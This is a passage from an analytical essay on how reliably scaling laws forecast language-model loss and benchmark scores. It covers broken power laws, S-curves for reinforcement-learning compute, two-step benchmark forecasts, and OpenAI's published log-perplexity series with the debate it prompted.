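y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁·f₁) · …

Here y is the error and x is a single measure of scale. Below x = d₁ the removable error falls with exponent c₀, and above it with exponent c₀ + c₁. f₁ sets how gradual the change is. If c₀ + c₁ is negative, the error rises after the bend. The equation has three constants plus three more for every bend, and with enough bends it can follow almost any smooth curve.

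This raises the concern that the equation can be made to fit almost any result. Runs that all lie below d₁ contain practically no information about the bend, so an analyst whose forecast turns out too low can place a bend just beyond the small runs and restore the fit. This makes the family of equations almost irrefutable. Once the constants and the number of bends are fixed, however, the broken law gives one number for the next run, and that forecast is still risky because the number can be wrong.

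Bryant and Liu's comparison partly tests whether flexibility also harms forecasts. The broken law, with two bends and nine constants, predicted the largest runs worse than Hoffmann's five-constant formula on all five language-model sweeps. Flexibility is probably not the main reason, because Alabdulmohsin's formula has fewer than half as many constants as the broken law and made almost the same errors. The broken law and Alabdulmohsin's formula both take a single input, while the loss depends on model size and data separately, and the broken law's extra bends did not make up for the missing input.

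*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the broken law to several inputs, including model size, dataset size, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. By a count of the terms in its equation, a version with three inputs and no bends can have about 24 constants, and a bend involving all three inputs adds five. The paper's justification for the extra inputs is a theorem of information theory, that knowing more about a run can never increase the uncertainty about its result. But the theorem assumes the analyst knows the true relationship, and someone estimating 24 constants from a limited number of runs can easily forecast worse than someone estimating five.

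Some of the equation's rules limit what the analyst can adjust. When the error turns upwards, for example because of overfitting, Caballero and colleagues add a rising power law to a falling one, and the two slopes then determine how sharp the turn is. Every plot in the paper includes held-out runs, and the paper reports that the equation extrapolates considerably more accurately than Hoffmann's or Muennighoff's formula. But the analyst also chooses which inputs share a term and how many bends each term has, and a held-out run tests the equation only if the analyst makes those choices without looking at that run.

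### Reinforcement learning follows an S-shape

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. Progress is usually expressed as a pass rate, the share of correct answers to held-out problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such training and fitted this equation:

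R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and B sets the steepness. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Far beyond C_mid, the gap to the ceiling shrinks almost exactly in proportion to C^(−B), so the last part of the curve is a power law that approaches a ceiling instead of a floor.

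Khatri and colleagues found that a power law with a ceiling fitted their largest run less well than an S-curve did. The run trained a model with eight billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, and its measured pass rate levelled off near 0.65. The power law put the ceiling at 1.0 when fitted to GPU-hours 1,500 to 50,000, and at 0.74 when the fit started at hour 5,000. The S-curve gave 0.645 both times, and when fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours it closely matched the rest of the run. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the S-curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and forecast up to 45,000.

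These tests are easier than the pretraining forecasts. Each one continues a single run, so the recipe and model size stay the same between the fit and the forecast, and the extrapolation ratio is only two or three. For example, if a run starts at a pass rate of 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.65, a B of 1 and a C_mid of 5,000 GPU-hours, the curve gives 0.609 at 50,000 GPU-hours and 0.629 at 100,000. A forecaster who expected no further gain would miss by only 0.02, about as much as the estimated ceiling varied between three runs of the same recipe. A curve with the wrong ceiling can also forecast well at 100,000 GPU-hours, since even a curve with a ceiling of 1.0 can rise very slowly.

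The ceiling can change even when the model and the problems stay the same. The estimate rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when Khatri and colleagues calculated the scores for the next token at higher numerical precision. The steepness of the curve depends partly on how well the software uses the hardware, because compute is measured in GPU-hours and a method that leaves fewer GPUs idle improves faster. Some recipes became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, so the claim of predictability covers only stable recipes. As with OpenAI's "properly-trained" models, the claim is testable only if someone can identify a stable recipe before the long run.

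Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-curve with a straight line against the logarithm of compute, R = R₀ + B·log(C/C_ref), which Meta has reported for its Muse Spark model. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps and continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Over the first 200 steps, both formulas explained more than 99 per cent of the variation on average, and the two curves were often almost identical. After step 200, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off and followed the S-curve better. A forecaster could not have known from the early fits which formula to use for which run. The straight line must fail eventually, since no pass rate can exceed 1, but a developer planning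 to double compute needs to know whether it will fail before the doubling is complete.

The reliability of the forecasts also depended on the test problems. Khatri's team checked their forecasts mainly on problems from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues used separate benchmarks and found that both formulas were fairly reliable for forecasting mathematics scores but less so for coding and planning.

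### What has to stay fixed

A scaling law with one power-law term, or Hoffmann's version with two, can be extrapolated with some confidence only under these conditions:

- **Fresh data.** Every token is new, or the sweep repeats its data in a way that the equation models.
- **One source of data.** The sweep and the large run use the same mixture of text and the same filter.
- **One rule for the settings.** The same rule sets the learning rate, weight decay and batch size at every scale.
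- **One way of spending compute.** Ensembling, or a new architecture, puts the run on another curve.
- **A suitable range.** The smallest runs are past the stage of near-random guessing. Khatri's team, for example, normally dropped about the first 1,500 GPU-hours from its fits.
- **One measure.** The loss comes from the same held-out text at every scale, and from the same point in the run, either the end or the lowest value.
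- **One stage of training.** A curve for pretraining loss does not give the pass rate after reinforcement learning.

A developer can check all of these before starting a large run. A sweep of smaller models cannot rule out a new limit on the loss that appears only at larger sizes, such as the overfitting that begins when the training text runs out.

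## Forecasting benchmark scores from small models

A loss forecast estimates how well a model will predict text on average. Most users instead want to know whether it can do particular tasks, such as solving a school mathematics problem or writing a working program. Developers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the share that the model answers correctly.

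Loss is a poor guide to any single ability because it averages over every token in the test text. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether a mathematical argument is right, and a larger model cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 to 1. The probability it gives to the right token rises from 5 to 37 per cent, but its average loss falls by only 0.002. With Delphi, Marin forecast loss to within 0.2 per cent at best. At a loss of 2.2, that is a margin of 0.004, which is larger than the difference between the two models. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, add that two models with the same average loss can have very different losses on individual tokens.

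### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small models lack and larger models have. Scores on tasks that require these abilities stay near random guessing across several model sizes, then climb steeply. Extrapolating from the small models would have predicted no progress.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. A test that gives credit only for a completely correct answer can turn a gradual improvement into a sudden one. If a model must get all ten steps of a problem right, and gets each step right independently with the same probability, its expected score is the tenth power of that probability.

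| Accuracy on each step | Problems solved | Loss on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 5.1 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1.1 |

If each row represents ten times the compute of the row above, single-step accuracy rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute. A researcher who gave 100 problems to the two smallest models would usually see at most one correct answer, and might conclude that they lacked the ability. The last column shows the negative logarithm of the probability of a fully correct answer, which falls smoothly throughout.

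Someone who needs complete solutions still faces the jump from 3 to 35 per cent. If the critique is right, a forecaster could have predicted the jump by measuring accuracy on single steps, but the forecast would have to be precise. If the true accuracy on each step is 0.90, a forecast of 0.88 gives a score of 28 per cent and a forecast of 0.92 gives 43 per cent. Real problems are also less tidy, because steps differ in difficulty and a model sometimes corrects an earlier mistake.

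The scoring method may not explain every jump in benchmark scores. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) accept that scoring thresholds can produce apparent emergence, but they cite other work that ties some jumps to the loss passing a certain level.

### Two steps from a training run to a score

The usual way to forecast a benchmark score is to forecast a smooth quantity first and then convert it to a score. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this for multiple-choice benchmarks, using task loss as the smooth quantity. Task loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes.

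They first fitted Hoffmann's formula to the task loss of small models, with separate constants for each benchmark. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts the task loss L into accuracy:

Accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here b is the score of a model that guesses, a + b is the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and k sets the steepness. The constant k is negative because the score rises as the loss falls. Putting the forecast loss of a larger model into this curve gives its forecast score.

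The second step loses information because the task loss leaves out the wrong options, which also affect the score. The model answers a question by picking the option with the lowest loss per byte. If a larger model assigns a lower loss to both the right answer and a tempting wrong one, its task loss improves but its score may not.

Changing how a benchmark presents its questions also affects the forecast, because it can make the same ability look smooth or erratic. Bhagia's team scored the text of each answer because models can't reliably pick an answer by its letter until they have several billion parameters. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared formats for MMLU, the exam-style test on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. When models answered by letter, training compute explained 28 per cent of the variation in loss, and the best model scored 82.0 per cent.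 When they had to continue the question with the answer text, compute explained 68 per cent of the variation, but the best score fell to 57.7 per cent. With a hybrid format that scores the letter and text together, compute explained 61 per cent and the best score was 81.3 per cent.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, as well as its loss. For each problem, it measured how often a model's program passed the tests, and then averaged the logarithms of these pass rates. According to Krajewski and colleagues, it fitted a power law to smaller models and extrapolated from a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. According to the GPT-4 report, OpenAI registered the predictions before training ended. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published chart shows the third-easiest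 group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI wrote that its predictions for the other five were almost as accurate, except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 fell short of the forecast. It gave no error figures.

Averaging the logarithms of pass rates makes the curve smoother but changes what is being forecast. If a model passes one problem 90 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time, its average pass rate is 45.5 per cent, while the average of the logarithms corresponds to 9.5 per cent. A correct forecast of the second number does not give the HumanEval score that developers usually report. The average also had to leave out the hardest problems, because small models never solved them and zero has no logarithm.

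Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, forecast an average over many benchmarks. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that the average error rate across 17 tasks followed

Error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

where L is the ordinary loss on held-out web text and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. Using 2.7 × 10^20 operations in total, they predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 1 percentage point. That model took about 20 times as much compute. For loss alone, they could forecast runs that took 300 times the compute of the fit, so the conversion to scores needed a more expensive set of small models.

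Gadre's team chose the 17 tasks from 46, requiring that at least one model with 154 million parameters score 10 points or more above chance on each. This rule excludes every task on which the small models all scored near chance, and the debate over emergence is about those tasks. The team also said that the error on a single task can be difficult to predict.

Bhagia and colleagues forecast scores on individual tasks using a "ladder" of 16 small models, which had 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The targets were two models from the Allen Institute for AI, one with 7 billion parameters trained on four trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on five trillion. Training the targets took about 80 and 200 times as much compute as training the largest model in the ladder. The ladder took 1 per cent as much compute as the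 two targets together.

| Benchmark | 7B predicted | 7B measured | 13B predicted | 13B measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
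| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

Forecasts for the first four benchmarks were within about 2 points of the measured scores, but those for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, were off by 10 and 11 points. On both ARC benchmarks, the first step overestimated the task loss and the second step underestimated the score for a given loss, so the errors added up. On OpenBookQA, the formula predicted a small gain from the 7B to the 13B model, but the measured score fell by 0.8 points. That benchmark has only 500 questions, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

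The table also shows why forecasts of averages look better than forecasts of single tasks. For the 7B model, the typical error on one benchmark was 3.8 points, but the predicted average over all eight was off by only 2.7 because some forecasts were too high and others too low. Averaging doesn't help a developer who wants to predict one ability.

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, argue that the two steps compound each other's errors and that one step is enough. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy Q directly to training compute C, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters:

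−log(Q) = A/C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled Q so that guessing scores zero. The ten-step example suggests why this form might work. If every step has the same loss, and that loss falls towards zero as a power law, then −log(Q) is ten times the loss per step and falls with the same exponent.

They fitted the formula to runs with 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 operations and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a science quiz, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren. With a hypothetical α of 0.3 and a score of 50 per cent at the largest compute used in the fit, the formula predicts 68 per cent at 6.7 times that compute, so a miss of 2 points is about a ninth of the predicted gain. This accuracy is respectable, but the extrapolation is far shorter than Bhagia's.

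The results also don't show which formula is right. Krajewski's team fitted the "broken" scaling law with one bend to the same runs. Its average error was 2.5 points, and it beat the simpler formula on six of the 12 benchmarks. For the simple formula they used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so this method also can't forecast scores on a benchmark until the small models have begun to succeed at it.

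### Tasks that no simple curve fits

Some benchmark scores level off as models grow, and a few, mostly on benchmarks designed to show this, get worse. An S-curve that rises as the loss falls can describe a plateau at its ceiling but not a decline. Bhagia's team dropped two of their ten benchmarks, BoolQ and Winogrande, because scores did not rise steadily along the ladder. That was a reasonable way to study the method, but the reported errors cover only the tasks that looked predictable beforehand.

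Hu and colleagues argue that no simple formula can cover the whole range of behaviour, and that the average loss discards information a forecaster needs. They tested S-curves using the model's true loss at every point, as though the first step of the forecast were perfect, and the curves still missed by 3.6 points on average over 66 tasks. The errors were about four times as large on models from other developers, with different training data and architectures, as on repeats of the original runs with a new random seed.

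One alternative is a neural network with 19.5 million parameters, trained on 9,504 records of how a model's score changed during training. It uses the scores from the first fifth of a new run and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens to predict the remaining scores, with an average error of 2.0 points. It also gives a range for each forecast, and 78 per cent of the measured scores fell inside ranges meant to contain 80 per cent.

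This is good evidence against S-curves based on average loss, but weaker evidence that every simple formula must fail. Part of the network's advantage comes from using the run's early scores, which the S-curves didn't use. On eight of the ten benchmarks that Hu and colleagues list separately, a version of the network given no loss information beat the version given average losses. The need for early scores also limits the network's use, because a developer can't forecast a run with it until the first fifth of training is done.

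No method accurately predicted scores on BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The best method missed by 5.2 points, the S-curve by 6.5, and always predicting the average score from the training runs by 7.0. Winogrande, the other benchmark that Bhagia excluded, was much easier to predict, with S-curve errors of 1.7 points in Hu's test, so a benchmark that looks erratic on one ladder may be predictable on another.

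### When every small model scores near zero

The conversion curve has four constants, and small models' scores determine only some of them. For example, two S-curves can have the same steepness (k = −5) and no credit for guessing but differ in their other two constants. One has a ceiling of 100 per cent and a midpoint at a loss of 1.00, and the other has a ceiling of 50 per cent and a midpoint at 1.14.

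| Task loss | Score, ceiling 100% | Score, ceiling 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1.8 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1.6 | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 88% | 47% |

If every model in a sweep had a loss of 1.6 or more, the sweep could not distinguish these curves, even with thousands of questions. A perfect forecast of the larger model's task loss would not help, because a loss of 0.6 could correspond to a score of 47 or 88 per cent, depending on the curve.

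Marin forecast the largest Delphi model's scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K by the same process as its loss, with an added step to convert loss to accuracy. But Delphi models trained with fewer than 10^22 operations answered only 0.5 to 2 per cent of the GSM8K problems correctly. According to *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), Marin therefore fitted the conversion on models from other developers.

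Van Adrichem's team also measured the error in forecasts made only from smaller models' scores. The largest Delphi model, trained with 10^23 operations, scored 25.9 per cent on their GSM8K test. An S-curve fitted to the scores of models trained with up to 10^20 operations predicted a score 13 points lower. Adding models trained with up to 10^22 operations reduced the error only to 12 points, while a fit to the three smallest budgets predicted too high a score. For another family of models, a similar fit to its two smallest models predicted nearly 100 per cent for a model that scored 12 per cent.

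One remedy is to make the benchmark easier by a controlled amount. In one version, van Adrichem and colleagues combined each Delphi model's next-token scores with those of a stronger model that had the worked solution in front of it. The weight H on the stronger model runs from zero, which is the original benchmark, upwards. Accuracy rose smoothly with H even for models that scored near zero unaided, and the team fitted an S-curve to the sum

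β₁·log₁₀(C) + β₂·H + β₃

In this formula, a given amount of help raises accuracy as much as multiplying compute by a fixed factor. The small models' scores with hints therefore show how steeply accuracy will rise with compute. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark. When the formula was fitted to models with at most 10^20 operations, its forecast came within 3 points of the largest Delphi model's score.

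The method needed many runs to be accurate. Its average error was 3.3 points with three random seeds at most of the budgets, and 10.2 with one seed. The team already had the largest model's score when they designed the method, and their main comparison left out families in which every model scored above zero, where an ordinary fit has more useful data. The reported fall in median error from 21 points to 4.3 therefore describes the cases in which hints are most likely to help.

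Allowing several attempts at each problem also raises small models' scores further above zero. In the ten-step example, a model with an accuracy of 0.7 on each step solves 3 per cent of the problems in one attempt, but about 60 per cent if it has 32 independent attempts and needs to succeed only once. *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) examines this measure and reports that the number of attempts changes how accurately the fitted laws extrapolate. Each attempt requires more compute, and van Adrichem and colleagues note that the total can become prohibitive on hard benchmarks.

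### Borrowing the conversion curve

A two-step forecast requires a fixed benchmark, prompt format and scoring rule, along with good estimates of the guessing score, the ceiling, and the curve's midpoint and steepness. The ceiling is often below 100 per cent because some benchmarks contain mislabelled or ambiguous questions. The forecast also assumes that large models lie on the same curve as small ones. The curve has to describe the right stage of training, since a base model's score can change greatly in later training. To account for this, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* fits S-curves to the highest scores that models with a given amount of pretraining compute reach after later training.

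If models from different developers follow the same curve, a forecaster can estimate the missing constants from other developers' models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto tested a related idea in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, using 77 public base models from 21 families. Three factors explained about 97 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores, and within a family the main factor rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Families differed mostly in how efficiently they turned compute into ability. Across this many models, several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve, which Ruan and colleagues could predict from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

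Held and colleagues found more direct support. They used their own models to fit the conversion from MMLU loss to accuracy, and it also predicted the accuracy of models from Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute. By contrast, Hu and colleagues saw fourfold errors on unfamiliar models. This may be because Held's team used the loss on the MMLU questions themselves, whereas Hu's S-curves used the average loss on general text.

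Borrowing outside models weakens the test. If some of them are stronger than the model in the forecast, the developer extrapolates only the task loss and reads the score off a part of the curve that existing models already cover. A success would be evidence that the task loss is predictable and that the new model resembles existing ones. It would not show that the larger model's ability could be predicted from small models alone. The extrapolation ratio of 300 for Delphi's loss would also overstate how far the score had been extrapolated.

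Outside models also narrow the range of plausible results, against which Meehl judged the size of an error. Without them, the largest Delphi model might have scored almost anything on GSM8K. A forecaster who knows how other models of similar compute perform would already expect a score within a much smaller range, so coming within 3 points is less impressive. The developer can also adjust the forecast by choosing which reference models to use, unless the list is public before the run ends. The forecast can still fail, for example if the new model's training data contains unusually little mathematics, or if the reference models were trained on the test questions and score too well for their loss.

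A frontier developer can't borrow in this way, because no existing model has reached the scores in question. To forecast GPT-4's HumanEval performance, OpenAI had to rely on its own smaller models, and it could do so only for problems those models sometimes solved.

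## What the published losses of frontier models show

The few companies that can afford the largest training runs seldom publish a run's compute, data or loss. Outsiders who want to know whether the power law still holds at that scale have to rely on press reports, finished products and an occasional chart. They can't hold anything fixed when comparing releases, because a developer may change the model's size, data, training recipe and post-training from one to the next.

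### Reports of a slowdown

According to Transformer's 2025 news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, headlines in autumn 2024 announced the death of scaling. Companies were reportedly no longer getting enough in return for ever larger pretraining runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointed many people, which seemed to confirm the reports.

A power law predicts diminishing returns. Under the hypothetical law with a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.15, the fourth tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 0.10. That is about a third of the reduction from the first tenfold increase, for a thousand times as much additional compute. A company can reasonably decide that the next run isn't worth the money even if every loss so far has matched the curve exactly.

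The hypothetical law predicts a loss of 2.05 at 1,000 units. A measured loss of 2.15 from a sound run would be evidence that scaling had failed, but disappointment with a model that reached 2.05 would not. The slowdown reports described returns and impressions, and gave no forecast to compare with a result. They don't support the power law either, because a loss that fell in a straight line against the logarithm of compute would also give diminishing gains per operation.

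### OpenAI's log-perplexity series

In November 2026, OpenAI published actual losses. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, charts the log-perplexity of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Pachocki argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and to agree on limits to development. He acknowledged that publishing the numbers gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

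The test text comes from OpenAI's internal code, as it did for the GPT-4 forecast. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI held back from training. Microsoft then tested its own MAI-2 Base on the same text. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 and said this was in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He said the two companies' numbers are directly comparable because both use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

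In the table, the typical probability is e raised to the power of minus the loss.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 44% | not discussed |
| A later OpenAI model, unnamed | about 0.76 | 47% | new results in mathematics |

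Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that "groundbreaking results" began once it upgraded to the model at about 0.76. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, guesses from the chart's labels that this model was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on the same pretraining run.

Most of the fall in loss came at the two ends of the series. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2's loss differed little from GPT-4's, although the models were released almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. GPT-4.5 was the exception, with a loss similar to that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more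 than a year later. So although GPT-4.5 had disappointed people, it was much better at predicting text than its contemporaries, as one would expect of a larger model.

The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, in early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines, joined at February 2026, to the losses plotted against release date. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model.

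The slow rate is an average over an uneven period. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, as much as the fitted slow line falls in more than three and a half years, and OpenAI achieved that drop in about one. The second line is also fitted to less than a year of releases, and the location of the break was chosen after the data were in. The ratio of seven describes 2026 reasonably well, but it is a poor basis for extrapolating several years ahead.

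### Why a plot against dates cannot test the law

A scaling law relates loss to compute, but OpenAI's chart plots loss against time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the chart as evidence that larger and better pretraining still helps, and said he would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute.

Suppose a developer trains every model with 10 units of compute for three years and then moves to 1,000 units within a few months. Under the hypothetical law, the loss stays at 2.41 for three years and then drops to 2.05. A plot of loss against date looks like a plateau followed by a breakthrough, even though every point lies on the same curve of loss against compute. A real failure of the power law, followed by a better training recipe, could produce the same plot.

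gw thinks that something close to the first story happened. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved its problems around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research to a stock of unused computing capacity. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out of its report. The timing fits, because the five or six months between the March model and GPT-6.2 would be long enough for a large run, which outsiders usually estimate at three or four months. gw does not claim that the account is definitely true.

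Pachocki gave a compatible explanation, attributing the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and less to automation, although AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Neither explanation can be used to test the law unless each model's compute is known. Better research also moves a model to a different scaling curve, so the compute figures would not be enough if the training recipe changed with every release.

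### Doubts about the measurement

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written on the economics of scaling, suspects that the chart's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and he notes that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small.

He also reports a concern that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text contains. If a piece of code is 300 tokens long and a model's loss on it is 0.91, the total loss is 273. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 270 tokens, a model that predicts the code exactly as well has a loss of 273/270, or 1.01. That increase of 0.10 is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

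The real effect on code may be much smaller. If the new tokenizer produces fewer tokens and OpenAI made no correction, every model from GPT-4o onwards looks worse than it should compared with GPT-4. The flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 would then include some real progress, and the contrast with 2026 would be too sharp. The error could not have caused the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. Suleyman suggested that laboratories report bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, so it does not depend on the tokenizer. In the example, it is 0.39 under both tokenizers.

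All the models were tested on the same small text, so if it happens to be unusually easy or hard, the effect largely cancels out of the comparison. But a team that repeatedly chooses between recipes by their loss on that text may end up with recipes that suit it in particular, and Pachocki describes these as the numbers OpenAI relies on most to gauge progress in pretraining. Microsoft's result is some evidence against such overfitting, because MAI-2 Base did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Microsoft had probably not chosen its recipe by its loss on OpenAI's code.

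Differences in training data are harder to allow for. A model trained on more code will predict code better, whether or not it has improved at anything else. Pachocki accepts this for the oldest models, calling code "a poor proxy" for the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were trained on a different kind of text. The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to every later change in the data.

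Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found that such changes are large. They combined the public training recipe and the public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with up to 10^19 operations. At 10^19 operations, the newer data improved models as much as using 12 times as much compute would have, and the newer recipes as much as using 3.7 times as much. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because they objected to comparing losses on a fixed text when the training data varied. Their runs were tiny by frontier standards, so the ratio between these gains may not hold for OpenAI's models, but their objection to comparing losses applies at any size.

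### A forecast for 0.68 to 0.70

Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki ended by predicting "further transformative capabilities" once base models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. At 0.69, a model typically gives the right token a probability of one half. The forecast is his own, and he is an executive at OpenAI, whose models it concerns. He added, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and said that OpenAI might not be testing for them today.

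He gave no date. At the fast rate that Cotra and colleagues fitted, a developer starting from 0.76 would enter the window in about five months and reach its lower end in about six. At the slow rate, this would take between 2.7 and 3.6 years.

Converting the loss difference into compute is no more certain, because nobody knows the loss floor for this text. Suppose the scaling exponent is 0.15 and the training recipe stays the same. If the floor is 0.3, going from 0.76 to 0.69 reduces the removable loss from 0.46 to 0.39, which takes about 3 times the compute. If the floor is 0.6, the same improvement reduces the removable loss from 0.16 to 0.09, which takes about 46 times the compute.

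Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of his measure. As models approach the floor, he expects progress in perplexity to look slower while smaller gains correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. That may well be true, but it makes the link between loss and ability harder to refute. New abilities then support the link whether the fall in loss is large or tiny, since a tiny fall may mean the model is near the floor.

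The forecast does poorly on most of the questions drawn from Meehl. It fixes the loss in advance, but only as the condition under which the predicted abilities should appear. Almost anyone who expects AI to keep improving would agree with it. It also has no clear way to fail. If nothing striking appeared at a loss of 0.69, one could say that nobody had yet run the right test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, replied to the chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki himself wrote that it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would arrive at those thresholds, and he made the matches in the right-hand column of the table above afterwards.

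Evidence also suggests that a given loss does not correspond to a fixed level of ability. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses and very different abilities, and Pachocki notes that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model without reducing its perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Ivanov measured this effect by comparing open-weight reasoning models' scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same base-model loss, the score rose over time 52 per cent as fast as among the best open models, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. The result changed little whether he measured the loss on code, web text or other training data.

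Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below certain losses until they can monitor their models better. If Ivanov's result also held for the closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, such a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. These objections concern loss as a measure of ability and do not address whether a developer can forecast the loss itself.

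### Testing the weak and strong scaling hypotheses

In 2024, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin similarly distinguished a weak scaling hypothesis, which a flattening loss would refute, from a strong one. The strong hypothesis holds that new abilities emerge unpredictably as the loss falls, and they considered it unfalsifiable. OpenAI's series can be used to check both parts of this argument.

The weak hypothesis is harder to refute from outside than they suggested. The loss nearly stopped falling for almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet few people would now call the hypothesis refuted. The obvious defence is that pretraining compute had not grown much either, in which case the hypothesis predicted no fall. That defence is legitimate if it is true, but only OpenAI can check it, because a chart of losses and dates doesn't show compute. A developer that knows its own compute and has published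 a forecast, as Marin did, can refute the weak hypothesis in a single run.

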